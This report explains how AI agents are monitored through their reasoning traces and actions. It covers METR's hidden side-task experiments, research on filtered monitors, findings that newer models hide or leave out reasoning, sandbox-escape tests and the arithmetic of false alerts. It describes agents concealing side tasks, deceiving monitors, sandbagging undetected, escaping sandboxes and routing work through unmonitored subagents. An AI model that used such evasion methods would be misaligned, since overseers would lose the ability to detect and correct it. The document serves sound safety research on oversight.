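OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the exact size of the trade-off is uncertain. The capability tests were also similar to what the models had trained on. Still, the trade-off would suit the ticket company, which doesn't need the best available model to find a rounding error and could accept a slower agent for any work involving its live database. It is much less attractive to a developer that wants its strongest model to do research.

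### METR's test with hidden side tasks

An agent can misbehave by doing something extra while carrying out its assigned work as normal. In January 2026, METR tested how well monitors detect this. It gave each agent a main task and a secret side task, and told the agent to avoid alerting the monitor. The monitor knew only about the main task and had to estimate the probability that the agent was doing anything else.

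METR's experiment had six main tasks, from looking up an election result to a long machine-learning exercise, and nine side tasks. The side tasks included copying a phrase into a file, installing a package with a known security hole and solving a mathematical puzzle. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent had no side task. This made the comparison fairer, because a monitor couldn't improve its recall just by flagging more runs.

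The average catch rate across all monitors rose from 52% to 80% for GPT-5 when monitors could read the agent's reasoning, and from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include only runs in which the agent completed the side task. METR originally reported a larger gain for GPT-5, from 39% to 92%, and has corrected the numbers twice, so some sources may still cite the older figures.

The results for the two models are not directly comparable, partly because the sets of runs were different. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's full reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces were summaries, which might have left out the incriminating parts. The monitors also caught Claude more often from its actions alone, so the reasoning had less to add. METR's test can't separate the effects of these differences.

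Detection rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. When the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, an agent's chance of success rose with its advantage over the monitor, which METR measured by the length of the software tasks each could complete. This fits the concern about using old models to supervise new ones, although GPT-4o's success as a monitor in 2025 shows that access to the reasoning can make up for a large difference in ability.

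The agents were mostly clumsy at hiding their secret tasks. Some announced the task in their visible messages, and GPT-5 sometimes ran the same suspicious command twice. But in a few runs they hid it well. In one, o3-pro had to get a password out of a small chatbot, and its secret task was to copy a given phrase into a file. It tried the phrase on the chatbot as a guess, then saved it in its notes as a candidate password. Every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score.

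Monitors often detected the relevant action but gave it an innocent explanation. For example, GPT-4o detected that an agent had installed a program that looks for security weaknesses in a computer, but judged that this might be part of getting the password. The monitor was not suspicious enough, and more information doesn't necessarily fix that.

### When more information makes a monitor worse

In 2026, another group of researchers directly tested whether monitors do better with more information. They used three collections of tasks, including the SHADE-Arena exercises on which Anthropic has tested its own monitor. In these tasks, an agent attempts sabotage or another side task during legitimate work. Some monitors read only the agent's tool calls, some only its other text, and some both. In a fourth design, one model read everything and picked out the most suspicious passages, and a second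 model judged the session from those passages and a description of the assigned task.

In seven of eight combinations of monitor and task collection, a monitor given filtered information did better than one that read everything. But a monitor that read only actions, with no reasoning, came last in five of the eight and first in none.

The researchers attribute the problem to how openly the agents described their side tasks. An agent would often state its side task in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it. The monitor then treated the task as the user's request, even though its input also included the user's real instructions. At the ticket company, the trace might mention "the database reset" so often and so matter-of-factly that the monitor would treat it as part of the job. A second model that received only the request to fix a refund test and the passage about resetting live tables would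 be more likely to detect the mismatch.

The two-step design worked best on a collection of short coding problems. With the small model GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best monitor. Using the stronger GPT-4.1 for the final judgement increased the lead to 31.5 points. The extra cost was modest because the stronger model read only a few passages.

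The design was less successful on SHADE-Arena, where the first model often accepted the agent's justification and failed to pick out the worst passages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor, reading everything worked best there. Smaller monitors gained more from filtering in every collection, so the advantage may shrink as monitors improve. But companies tend to monitor large volumes of traffic with cheaper models, which are the most likely to benefit from filtering.

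These findings and the similar result for Anthropic's pre-action reviewer support giving a monitor the reasoning in a form that keeps the user's request in view, rather than hiding the trace or adding all of it to the file.

### Why the results differ

The benefit of adding the trace depends first on how clearly the actions alone show what the agent is doing. When an agent runs a program to look for security holes, a monitor can recognize this from the actions, so the trace can raise recall only slightly. The trace matters much more for an ambiguous edit, such as the changed refund figure. When the agent acts from habit, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, the trace may mislead the monitor.

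OpenAI found that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor, but the researchers who filtered information found that it could also make sabotage harder to find for a monitor reading only the agent's text. On their subtle coding tasks, that monitor caught 61.7% of the sabotage by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode off, but only 20.0% with it on, when the transcripts were about ten times longer. With the best filtering, the model was easier to monitor with reasoning on than off. A long trace seems to contain more evidence, but the monitor has to find it. The transcripts in these tasks had at most about 40,000 tokens, far fewer than the sessions in which Anthropic's monitor missed most of the attacks.

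A summary is quicker to read than the full trace, but the model that writes it may leave out important evidence. If it is instructed to describe the agent's progress, for example, it may omit a single sentence stating that a table belongs to the live database. The two-step monitor also discards most of the trace, but it does so while looking for misbehaviour. METR's small gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with this difference but doesn't establish it.

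The monitor's ability limits how much a reasoning trace can help. A trace can fail because it lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't use it. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agent that reasons in French and a monitor that reads only English. The trace doesn't have to include what the monitor already knows. Guan and colleagues point out that an agent can leave out the fact that two times two is four without confusing such a monitor.

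A plausible excuse in the reasoning trace can fool even a capable monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it, and that a model can do well on every measure of how good its reasoning looks and still evade monitors. It is therefore more useful for a developer to measure how much misbehaviour its own monitor catches than to rely on a general score for the clarity of the traces.

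### From staged misbehaviour to live traffic

In most of these experiments, the agent misbehaves on instruction, so the researchers know which sessions are bad and can show the same ones to several monitors. If one monitor misses an obvious side task that another catches, it has a real weakness, which the company can correct before relying on it. Such differences between monitors are more likely to carry over to live work than the catch rates themselves.

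An agent with secret instructions also reasons differently from one that misbehaves on its own. It may write about "the side task", a phrase that the overeager agent at the ticket company would never use. That agent would more likely write that the tables looked like test data, or that the engineer surely wanted the tests to pass. The staged trace could be easier to judge because it mentions a secret, or harder because it makes the side task sound like an order from the user. The monitors' behavior in these experiments makes both possibilities plausible, so we can't safely assume that staged tests err in one direction.

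Baker and colleagues' result is especially valuable because the cheating they studied was spontaneous. But it occurred during training, where the same two tricks appeared repeatedly. In a company's live traffic, a serious case may occur only once, in a type of session that no test included.

Few of the agents in staged tests tried hard to hide, which probably inflated the monitors' results. METR neither trained its agents to conceal a side task nor searched for the instructions that would make them best at it. In the filtering experiments, monitors that read the reasoning did much better when the researchers had told the agent that its notes were private, while monitors that read only actions did about equally well either way. An agent that expects someone to read its notes may therefore reveal less. OpenAI reported later in 2026 that its Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning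 when testers told them to.

The false-positive rates don't transfer easily to live use either. METR's 5% was a sensible choice for an experiment with about 120 innocent runs, though only about six of those runs determined each threshold. The same rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms a month from the ticket company's 100,000 ordinary sessions. A live monitor would have to flag a far smaller share of ordinary sessions, and might then miss many of the cases it caught in the test.

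OpenAI notes that if models misbehave less often in tests, there will be fewer cases from which to measure a monitor's recall. Models may also come to recognise the tests. Real sessions in which agents misbehaved would make better test cases. The large developers presumably have many, but they have commercial reasons not to share them. A collection of these sessions would also leave out those that nobody caught, as METR's catalogue of incidents does.

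## Experiments on whether reasoning traces stay informative

A monitor that works well on one model may work badly on its successor if the new model's reasoning trace is less informative. The new model may solve problems without writing down its reasoning, control what it writes, or drift away from ordinary language. Researchers test for each separately.

| Problem | What the ticket company's monitor might read | How researchers measure it |
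|---|---|---|
| Unwritten reasoning | Nothing about the stray token before the agent uses it | They stop the model from reasoning in writing and see how hard a problem it can still solve |
| Controlled reasoning | A long passage on rounding errors that never mentions the live database | They tell the model to keep something out of its reasoning and check whether it does |
| Drifting wording | Shorthand that the monitor can't follow | They rate how readable the trace is and whether it leaves out steps |

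The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release and has tracked these properties across them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties were weakening. AISI had expected some decline. That May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. But some of the properties have weakened faster than AISI anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the December announcement.

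### Reasoning that the model never writes down

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately and recording how long a person would need for the hardest problems it can still solve. The result is a time horizon, usually the human working time at which the model succeeds on half the problems, although the model itself answers in seconds.

AISI tested whether models could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could only solve problems that take such a student about 6 minutes. AISI's first estimate for Astra, in September, was 30 minutes, and the institute cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training,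 which would inflate the figure.

Outside researchers got a similar answer with a broader set of 37 benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought (CoT) at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Their estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the tests could not show the limit of its ability. The raw data gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. That assumption is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on it. The increase in ability is easier to see in the individual scores. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 39%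 right on competition mathematics and Astra got 77%. On a set of abstract pattern puzzles, the score rose from 1% to 55%. On sudoku, which requires many steps in a fixed order, it rose only from 25% to 31%.

A horizon based on a 50% success rate also overstates what an agent could safely attempt in secret, because an agent that planned thefts without writing out its reasoning and failed half the time would soon attract attention. At an 80% success rate, Astra's horizon fell to problems about a minute and a half long.

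Readers of the estimate disagreed about how much it matters. One argued that even four minutes of human-equivalent thought is enough for an agent to wonder about escaping and think of a harmless-looking way to explore the possibility, and that an agent on a long task can do this repeatedly. Another replied that an hour is still too short to plan a long campaign against a competent company's monitors, but found the trend very worrying. Both could be right, because an agent needs far more thought to copy itself to an outside server and stay hidden there than to use a stray token.

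### Control over what the trace contains

Chain-of-thought controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues measure it by giving a model a problem and a rule, such as to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". A model that can follow this harmless rule might also be able to leave out words that a monitor would look for, such as "live database".

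Results from March 2026 were reassuring because models were much worse at controlling their reasoning than their answers, even when they knew that a monitor was reading their reasoning. OpenAI, which collaborated on the work, found that larger models had more control and that control declined as models reasoned for longer.

A low score might mean that a model can't control its reasoning, or only that it hasn't been trained to. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested this for METR by giving four reasoning models extra training on 240 examples of following instructions in the trace. Their average score on Chen and colleagues' test, whose tasks differed from those in training, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The largest gains were in writing the reasoning in capitals or lower case, avoiding certain words and inserting specified sentences.

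The models still failed more than 90% of the time, so this training did not make them good at hiding anything. But it used only 100,000 to 300,000 tokens, very little for these companies, and the skill carried over to new tasks. A developer could therefore teach some of it by accident, for example if ordinary instruction-following training included the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that a similar accident may explain why Anthropic's models used to have far more control than OpenAI's, since Anthropic had mistakenly exposed traces to its reward process.

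Six months after the reassuring results, OpenAI's newer models were much better at following the rule. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed it 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. AISI also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do so in traces tens of thousands of words long. 凤凰网 notes that AISI explicitly told the models to do this and has no figures on how often it happens in normal use.

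Control over harmless words matters only if a model can also use it to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and that it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. In some tests, Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not done. Astra also tended to write less when it was misbehaving and knew a monitor would read its reasoning.

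OpenAI adds that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. The drop may well be real, because separate tests of Astra's behaviour also suggest an improvement. But a model that reveals less in its trace would also get fewer flags, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from better behaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes the same objection to other parts of OpenAI's evidence.

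### Wording that drifts

A model first learns language from text written mostly by people, so its early reasoning tends to read like human writing. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a private shorthand gets the same reward as clear English if it leads to the same answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (2025) therefore warns that traces may become less legible as developers do more of this training, even if no one intends it and the model isn't hiding anything.

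*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring a trace's legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the trace. Coverage here means whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer, not the share of traffic that a monitor reads. Both measures apply to difficult tasks that the model solved, since an easy task may need no written reasoning. If the ticket company's agent solved a hard problem and its trace jumped from the error message to the finished repair, the trace would be legible but have poor coverage.

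These measures are meant as an early warning. Scores should fall before monitoring fails, because a capable monitor may still be able to interpret a trace that a person can't follow. The measures don't test whether the trace is honest, so a developer would also need the controllability tests.

The most worrying version of drift is steganography, in which ordinary-looking text carries a hidden meaning. OpenAI tested Astra for this by giving it a secret mathematics problem to solve during other work. Astra could solve the problem, but a monitor that read everything and looked for unrelated mathematics always detected it. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning in its trace. However, mathematics may be particularly hard to hide, and this monitor had a specific target, which a live monitor usually doesn't have.

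### Why newer models are harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looked at each stage of building a model for factors that affect how well its reasoning can be monitored. The researchers studied models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down and their ability to control their reasoning traces. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

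They found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers spend enormous sums on lowering perplexity in the first stage of training because doing so makes models better at nearly everything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled further evidence for this link and wants every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models.

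Wang and colleagues found that control over the trace can also increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. In March, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers had found that reinforcement learning reduced control. The two results need not conflict, because reinforcement learning may increase control in some cases and reduce it in others, but they suggest that nobody yet knows which features of the training matter.

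If better pretraining is the main cause, a developer can't remove it without losing much of what makes the model useful. Wang and colleagues expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Wang's co-authors, wrote in September in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

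#### Recurrent depth

A model's design also limits how much it can calculate before writing each token. A standard language model runs its calculations through a fixed stack of layers to produce a token, so if it needs more steps in sequence than the stack allows, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model with 100 layers, for example, can do at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token, but up to a million over a trace of 10,000 tokens.

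METR's finding in early 2026, that the companies' best models had to write out any long step-by-step reasoning, rested on this limit.

Recurrent depth, or looping, relaxes this limit by running the same layers several times before the model writes anything. On 2 September 2026, *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) highlighted a report in the technology news outlet The Information that OpenAI was using a technique with Astra that would make models reveal less of their thinking. The report caused alarm, and some readers took it to mean that Astra no longer reasoned in words.

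According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses recurrent depth only to a small extent, and OpenAI believes this has done very little damage to monitorability so far. An OpenAI researcher attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to its architecture or any training pressure on the trace. According to the commentary, intelligence is probably not the whole explanation, because Astra's ability to reason without writing is well above the earlier trend. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes do improve unwritten reasoning.

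We therefore can't assume that METR's finding holds for Astra, because it covered the models of February and March, and a looped model can do more steps before writing than a standard model with the same layers. A few loops raise the limit but don't remove it. In the example above, running the stack twice would allow 200 steps per token instead of 100, and the model would still need a trace for a calculation of a million steps. Astra's strong results without a trace are compatible with this, since time horizons measure how long tasks take a person, and a model may find a much shorter route to the answer.

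More looping would be a greater concern. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measured monitorability in two openly available looped models, called Ouro, on eight tasks. When the researchers doubled the number of loops from four to eight, the traces stayed about the same length on most tasks, and changes in length were not significantly correlated with changes in monitorability. The study made only 32 comparisons, so it could have missed a weak correlation. Still, if a developer changes its model's architecture and the traces stay the same length, it shouldn't assume they are still as informative.

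### What agents still have to write

Reading traces still works best on hard tasks. OpenAI found no successful evasion by Astra in tasks that the model couldn't do without written reasoning. In one sandbox-escape test, Astra with guidance reliably kept its intentions out of the trace until it had written about 10,000 tokens, and then did so much less often. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In the large incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so their traces could reveal it to anyone who read them.

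OpenAI infers from its tests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that an agent can use its trace for the innocent parts of a harmful plan. The ticket company's agent might write out how the customer tables are organised, when the backups run and which machines can reach the internet. These notes could help it make a legitimate repair or steal the data. The agent would only have to leave its purpose unwritten, and keeping a purpose in mind takes far less computation than working out the plan.

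This objection seems right, so the time horizon for unwritten reasoning doesn't set a firm upper limit on the misbehaviour an agent could hide. A monitor that also reads actions has an advantage, because the agent must eventually act on those notes. According to one OpenAI researcher, the company's monitors that read both the trace and the actions still worked reliably on Astra in practice, although testers could sometimes get past them.

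### Keeping traces useful

The easiest precaution is not to reward a model for reasoning that satisfies a monitor, since Baker and colleagues showed that this can teach it to hide its intentions. This takes no extra work, but the developer gives up the possible benefits of rewarding good reasoning, which might make a model reason more safely and would help to supervise work whose results are hard to check. Even with this precaution, training a model to give answers that people like may also make its reasoning more agreeable, because the same parts of the model usually produce both.

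It may be possible to train for informative traces without a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its trace has high mutual information with its output, which roughly means that reading the trace makes the output easier to predict. They tried this on three models whose traces had become less useful, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged traces.

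This adds a stage of training, and a developer would have to check that the extra training didn't teach the model something else. A trace can also predict an action without explaining it. If the ticket company's agent wrote "now reset the tables", the trace would be highly informative about the next command, but the monitor would still have to work out that nobody had asked for the reset.

Developers could also limit looping and other designs that move reasoning out of the trace. This may make their models somewhat less capable, and a company that accepts the limit alone could fall behind its competitors. *Astra is hard to monitor* therefore argues for preventing a race to the bottom, through rules if necessary.

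#### Testing each new model

OpenAI began tracking controllability with GPT-5.4, and Astra's jump over its predecessor shows why a developer can't rely on an old model's result for a new one. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on traces in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The model doesn't have to write down everything it thinks, and it may do harmless tasks without any trace, as long as it can't do dangerous ones that way.

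The necessary tests are narrower than a general measure of honesty, but harder to build. We can't tell from a score on mathematics problems whether an agent could steal customer records without planning in writing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes monitoring as a sequence of five conditions and gives an indicator for each that developers could publish. If several indicators worsen together, the earliest condition in the sequence that no longer holds shows where monitoring first failed.

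Testing takes time just before a release, when companies have little to spare. AISI had limited time with Astra before its launch and couldn't finish testing how it behaves as an agent. Testing is harder still for outsiders because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. The researchers who estimated its time horizon had to instruct it to answer immediately and then confirm that it had used no reasoning tokens. Good tests also become too easy, as the ten nearly perfect scores in their study show, and somebody has to pay for harder ones.

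Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A good result from such a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary work.

#### Monitors that don't need the trace

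A developer can keep monitors that read only actions, or probes that read internal activations, as a backup in case reasoning traces stop being informative. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring for this reason, and its action-only monitors did better on Astra than on earlier models.

In the outside researchers' tests, monitors caught much less sabotage when they could not see the agent's reasoning. Astra, which also acted as a monitor, gave immediate verdicts on 263 cases of possible sabotage. With a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it saw the agent's reasoning and actions, but 54% when it saw only the actions. GPT-5.5 had almost the same results, so Astra, though newer and more capable, was not noticeably better at detecting sabotage without the trace.

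AISI's sandbox experiment suggests that monitoring actions alone is also becoming less reliable. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of attempts.

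The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI had also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The figure therefore measures what the model can do when it cooperates with the instruction, and gives little evidence of how often it would try to escape on its own.

Additional monitors are expensive to run, and each one adds false alarms for people to review. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, both for outside customers and for OpenAI's own staff, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

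Stronger sandboxes may be an easier way to help a monitor that reads only actions. In AISI's experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated series of actions. If the ticket company closed the easy routes from its development machines to the live database, an agent would need more steps to get there, and each step would be another chance for the monitor to catch it. Closing them would inconvenience the company's engineers, who probably use some of those routes themselves.

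## The arithmetic of gaps, errors and delay

A developer with limited engineering time may have to choose between improving its monitor and connecting more agents to it. Rough arithmetic can show which would catch more misbehaviour. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent sessions a year, and its monitor reads all but 0.1% of them. Serious misbehaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sessions the monitor reads. The monitor's recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%.

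| | Sessions a year |
|---|---|
| Unread | 10,000 |
| Read | 9,990,000 |
| Bad sessions among those read | About 100 |
| Bad sessions that the monitor flags | About 95 |
| Bad sessions that the monitor reads but misses | About 5 |
| Harmless sessions that the monitor flags | About 10,000 |

### Bad sessions in the gap

If the unread sessions are like the others, they contain one bad session every ten years on average. The monitor misses fifty times as many in the traffic it reads, so the developer should improve the monitor rather than close the gap.

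But the unread sessions may well be different. Let *u* be the unread share of *N* sessions, *r* the rate of serious misbehaviour in read sessions, and *k* the number of times likelier misbehaviour is in an unread session. The gap then contains *uN* × *kr* bad sessions, and the read traffic contains (1 − *u*)*N* × *r*. When we divide the first amount by the total, *N* and *r* cancel out:

share of bad sessions in the gap = *uk* / (*uk* + 1 − *u*)

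The share depends only on the size of the gap and on *k*, so calculating it does not require the true rate of misbehaviour, which no developer knows.

| *k* | Bad sessions in the gap | Share of all bad sessions | Bad sessions the monitor reads but misses | Share of all bad sessions that the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 5 | 5% | 5 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 5 | 86% |
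| 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 5 | 47% |

The gap contains as many bad sessions as the monitor misses when *k* = (1 − *u*)(1 − recall)/*u*, which is about 50 here. Below that, improving the monitor is worth more than reading the gap. Raising recall from 95% to 97% would catch two more bad sessions a year, whereas reading the whole gap at *k* = 1 would catch about one a decade. At *k* = 100, reading the whole gap would catch nine or ten a year.

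The recall in this calculation must cover the whole process, including the people at the end. In two of Anthropic's tests, a second stage of review discarded most of the attacks that the first had flagged. If only 40 of the hypothetical developer's 95 flagged cases reached a person, the process would miss 60 bad sessions a year, and *k* would have to be about 600 for the gap to matter as much as those misses. In that case, the developer should fix the second stage first.

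### How much likelier misbehaviour might be there

Length alone could raise *k* considerably. The ticket company's unmonitored trial sessions average 2,500 tool calls, compared with 50 in its ordinary coding sessions. If every call carries the same small risk, a trial session is about 50 times as likely to go wrong. This difference is enough to reach the example's break-even point without any assumptions about the model or its task.

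Unread sessions also tend to be unusual in other ways. They may involve an experimental model that nobody has finished testing, or a home-made setup without the standard safeguards. Some work goes unread because it is hard to monitor. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 evaluations. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that the institute was not monitoring the agents continuously. The institute said such tests are hard to monitor live because permitted and forbidden behaviour can both involve attacking computers.

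Ten in 122 is about 8%, roughly 8,000 times the rate in the example. But 8,000 isn't a valid estimate of *k*, because these were hacking tests with some safety filters off. eSecurity Planet also cautions that the results don't establish how the products behave in routine business use. Still, *k* measures the contrast between routine use and an unusual test, and values in the hundreds seem plausible.

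An agent that looks for unwatched routes could raise *k* even if it rarely finds one. Suppose a tenth of the agents behind the 100 bad sessions move their work into the gap. The gap then contains about 10 bad sessions and the read traffic about 90, which makes *k* about 110. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's test at Anthropic found that the monitoring missed subagents' calls entirely, so an agent could have left the monitored traffic just by delegating.

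Other features of the gap could lower *k*, perhaps below 1. The unread sessions might be short, simple jobs, such as reformatting a file, that give an agent little reason or opportunity to misbehave. An engineer who builds a local setup may also watch it more closely than a standard one. An agent that doesn't know which sessions go unread can't deliberately choose those sessions to misbehave in.

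Measuring *k* requires reading some of the unmonitored traffic. A developer that can't permanently connect a setup to the monitor could still run the monitor over a random sample of that setup's session records. If *k* were 1,000, one session in a hundred would be bad, so the sample would reveal the problem fairly quickly.

### Weighting by permissions

So far the calculation treats all bad sessions as equally harmful. To allow for permissions, a developer can calculate the expected harm of its gap, meaning the average over many years, as a sum over deployment types:

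expected harm = sum of (unread sessions × rate of serious misbehaviour × damage per bad session)

Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 unread sessions can edit only the agent's own branch, while 100 have administrator rights over live systems. The table gives both groups the same rate of misbehaviour so that only their permissions differ. The damage figures are invented too.

| Permissions | Unread sessions | Rate | Damage per bad session | Expected harm a year |
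|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own branch only | 9,900 | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $99 |
| Administrator rights | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $10,000 |

The 100 administrator sessions, which few people at the company may know about, make up 1% of the gap but 99% of its expected harm. If the five bad sessions the monitor misses each year have ordinary permissions, they do $5,000 of damage, half the expected harm from the administrator sessions.

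A developer can therefore raise its coverage figure while addressing little of the expected harm. Connecting the 9,900 ordinary sessions would raise coverage from 99.9% to 99.999% but address only 1% of that harm. The other 99% comes from the remaining 100 sessions, and connecting those would leave the published figure at 99.9%. This is a good reason to report coverage by type of deployment, as GovAI has requested. OpenAI's 99.9% figure applied to coding traffic, and Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the July 2026 incident.

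An average of $10,000 a year also understates the risk, which is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 million. If that loss would bankrupt a company, the company should spend much more than $10,000 a year to avoid it. Some damage, such as the theft of model weights, is hard to express in money. The ranking of the two groups is more reliable than the amounts, since the damage from administrator rights would have to be about a hundred times smaller to change the order.

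Removing unneeded rights from the administrator sessions may be better than monitoring them, because it reduces the damage from each bad session, including those the monitor would have missed.

### One real alert in a hundred

The developer's reviewers receive about 95 true alerts a year among 10,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are true is called precision. For a rate of misbehaviour *r*, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*, it is

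precision = *rR* / (*rR* + (1 − *r*)*F*)

which comes to 0.9% here. Better recall barely improves this. A perfect recall of 100% would add five true alerts and raise precision to 1%. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged 0.1% of harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. To be useful, it would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000, about the same as in the example above.

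The problem usually doesn't show up in tests of agent monitors because the tests contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors. In the test sets that mixed good and bad sessions, 16% to 86% of sessions were attacks or other anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. If half the sessions in a test were bad, the invented developer's monitor would have a precision of 99.9%.

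Abbasi and colleagues then calculated what would happen if only 2% of sessions contained a successful attack. One of their detectors did respectably on the usual measure, scoring an attack above a harmless session 88% of the time, but at the threshold they had fixed in training it produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision ranged from 4% to 12%, depending on what share of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks. A company whose engineers often do odd but legitimate things is therefore likely to see more false alerts than a benchmark suggests.

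The share of alerts that are true depends heavily on the assumed rate of misbehaviour. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a model-based judge of rogue agents has a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. It calculates that 60% of the judge's alerts would be true at "realistic base rates", for which it uses 8.1%. That rate may be realistic for minor breaches of instructions, but serious misbehaviour in the example is 8,100 times rarer. At that lower rate, the same judge would raise about 560,000 false alerts a year, and only one alert in 5,900 would be true.

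A monitor with a precision of 1% can still be useful. The hypothetical developer gets about 28 alerts a day. If each takes 15 minutes to review, the year's alerts take about 2,500 hours, or 27 hours for each serious case found. That is a small amount of work compared with most of the harms at stake. The greater danger is that reviewers stop paying attention. Axelsson believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. The recall of the whole process would then fall even though the monitor had not changed.

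### What no detections can prove

Now suppose that the developer's monitor reads *n* sessions and nobody finds a single serious case. If each session is bad with probability *r*, the chance of this is (1 − *rR*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*nrR*). That chance drops below 5% once *nrR* is greater than about 3. At 95% confidence, therefore,

*r* < 3 / (*n* × recall)

Medicine has long used the version without recall, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, or who have not yet seen a serious complication in their own patients. If none of 300 patients has had a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 1%.

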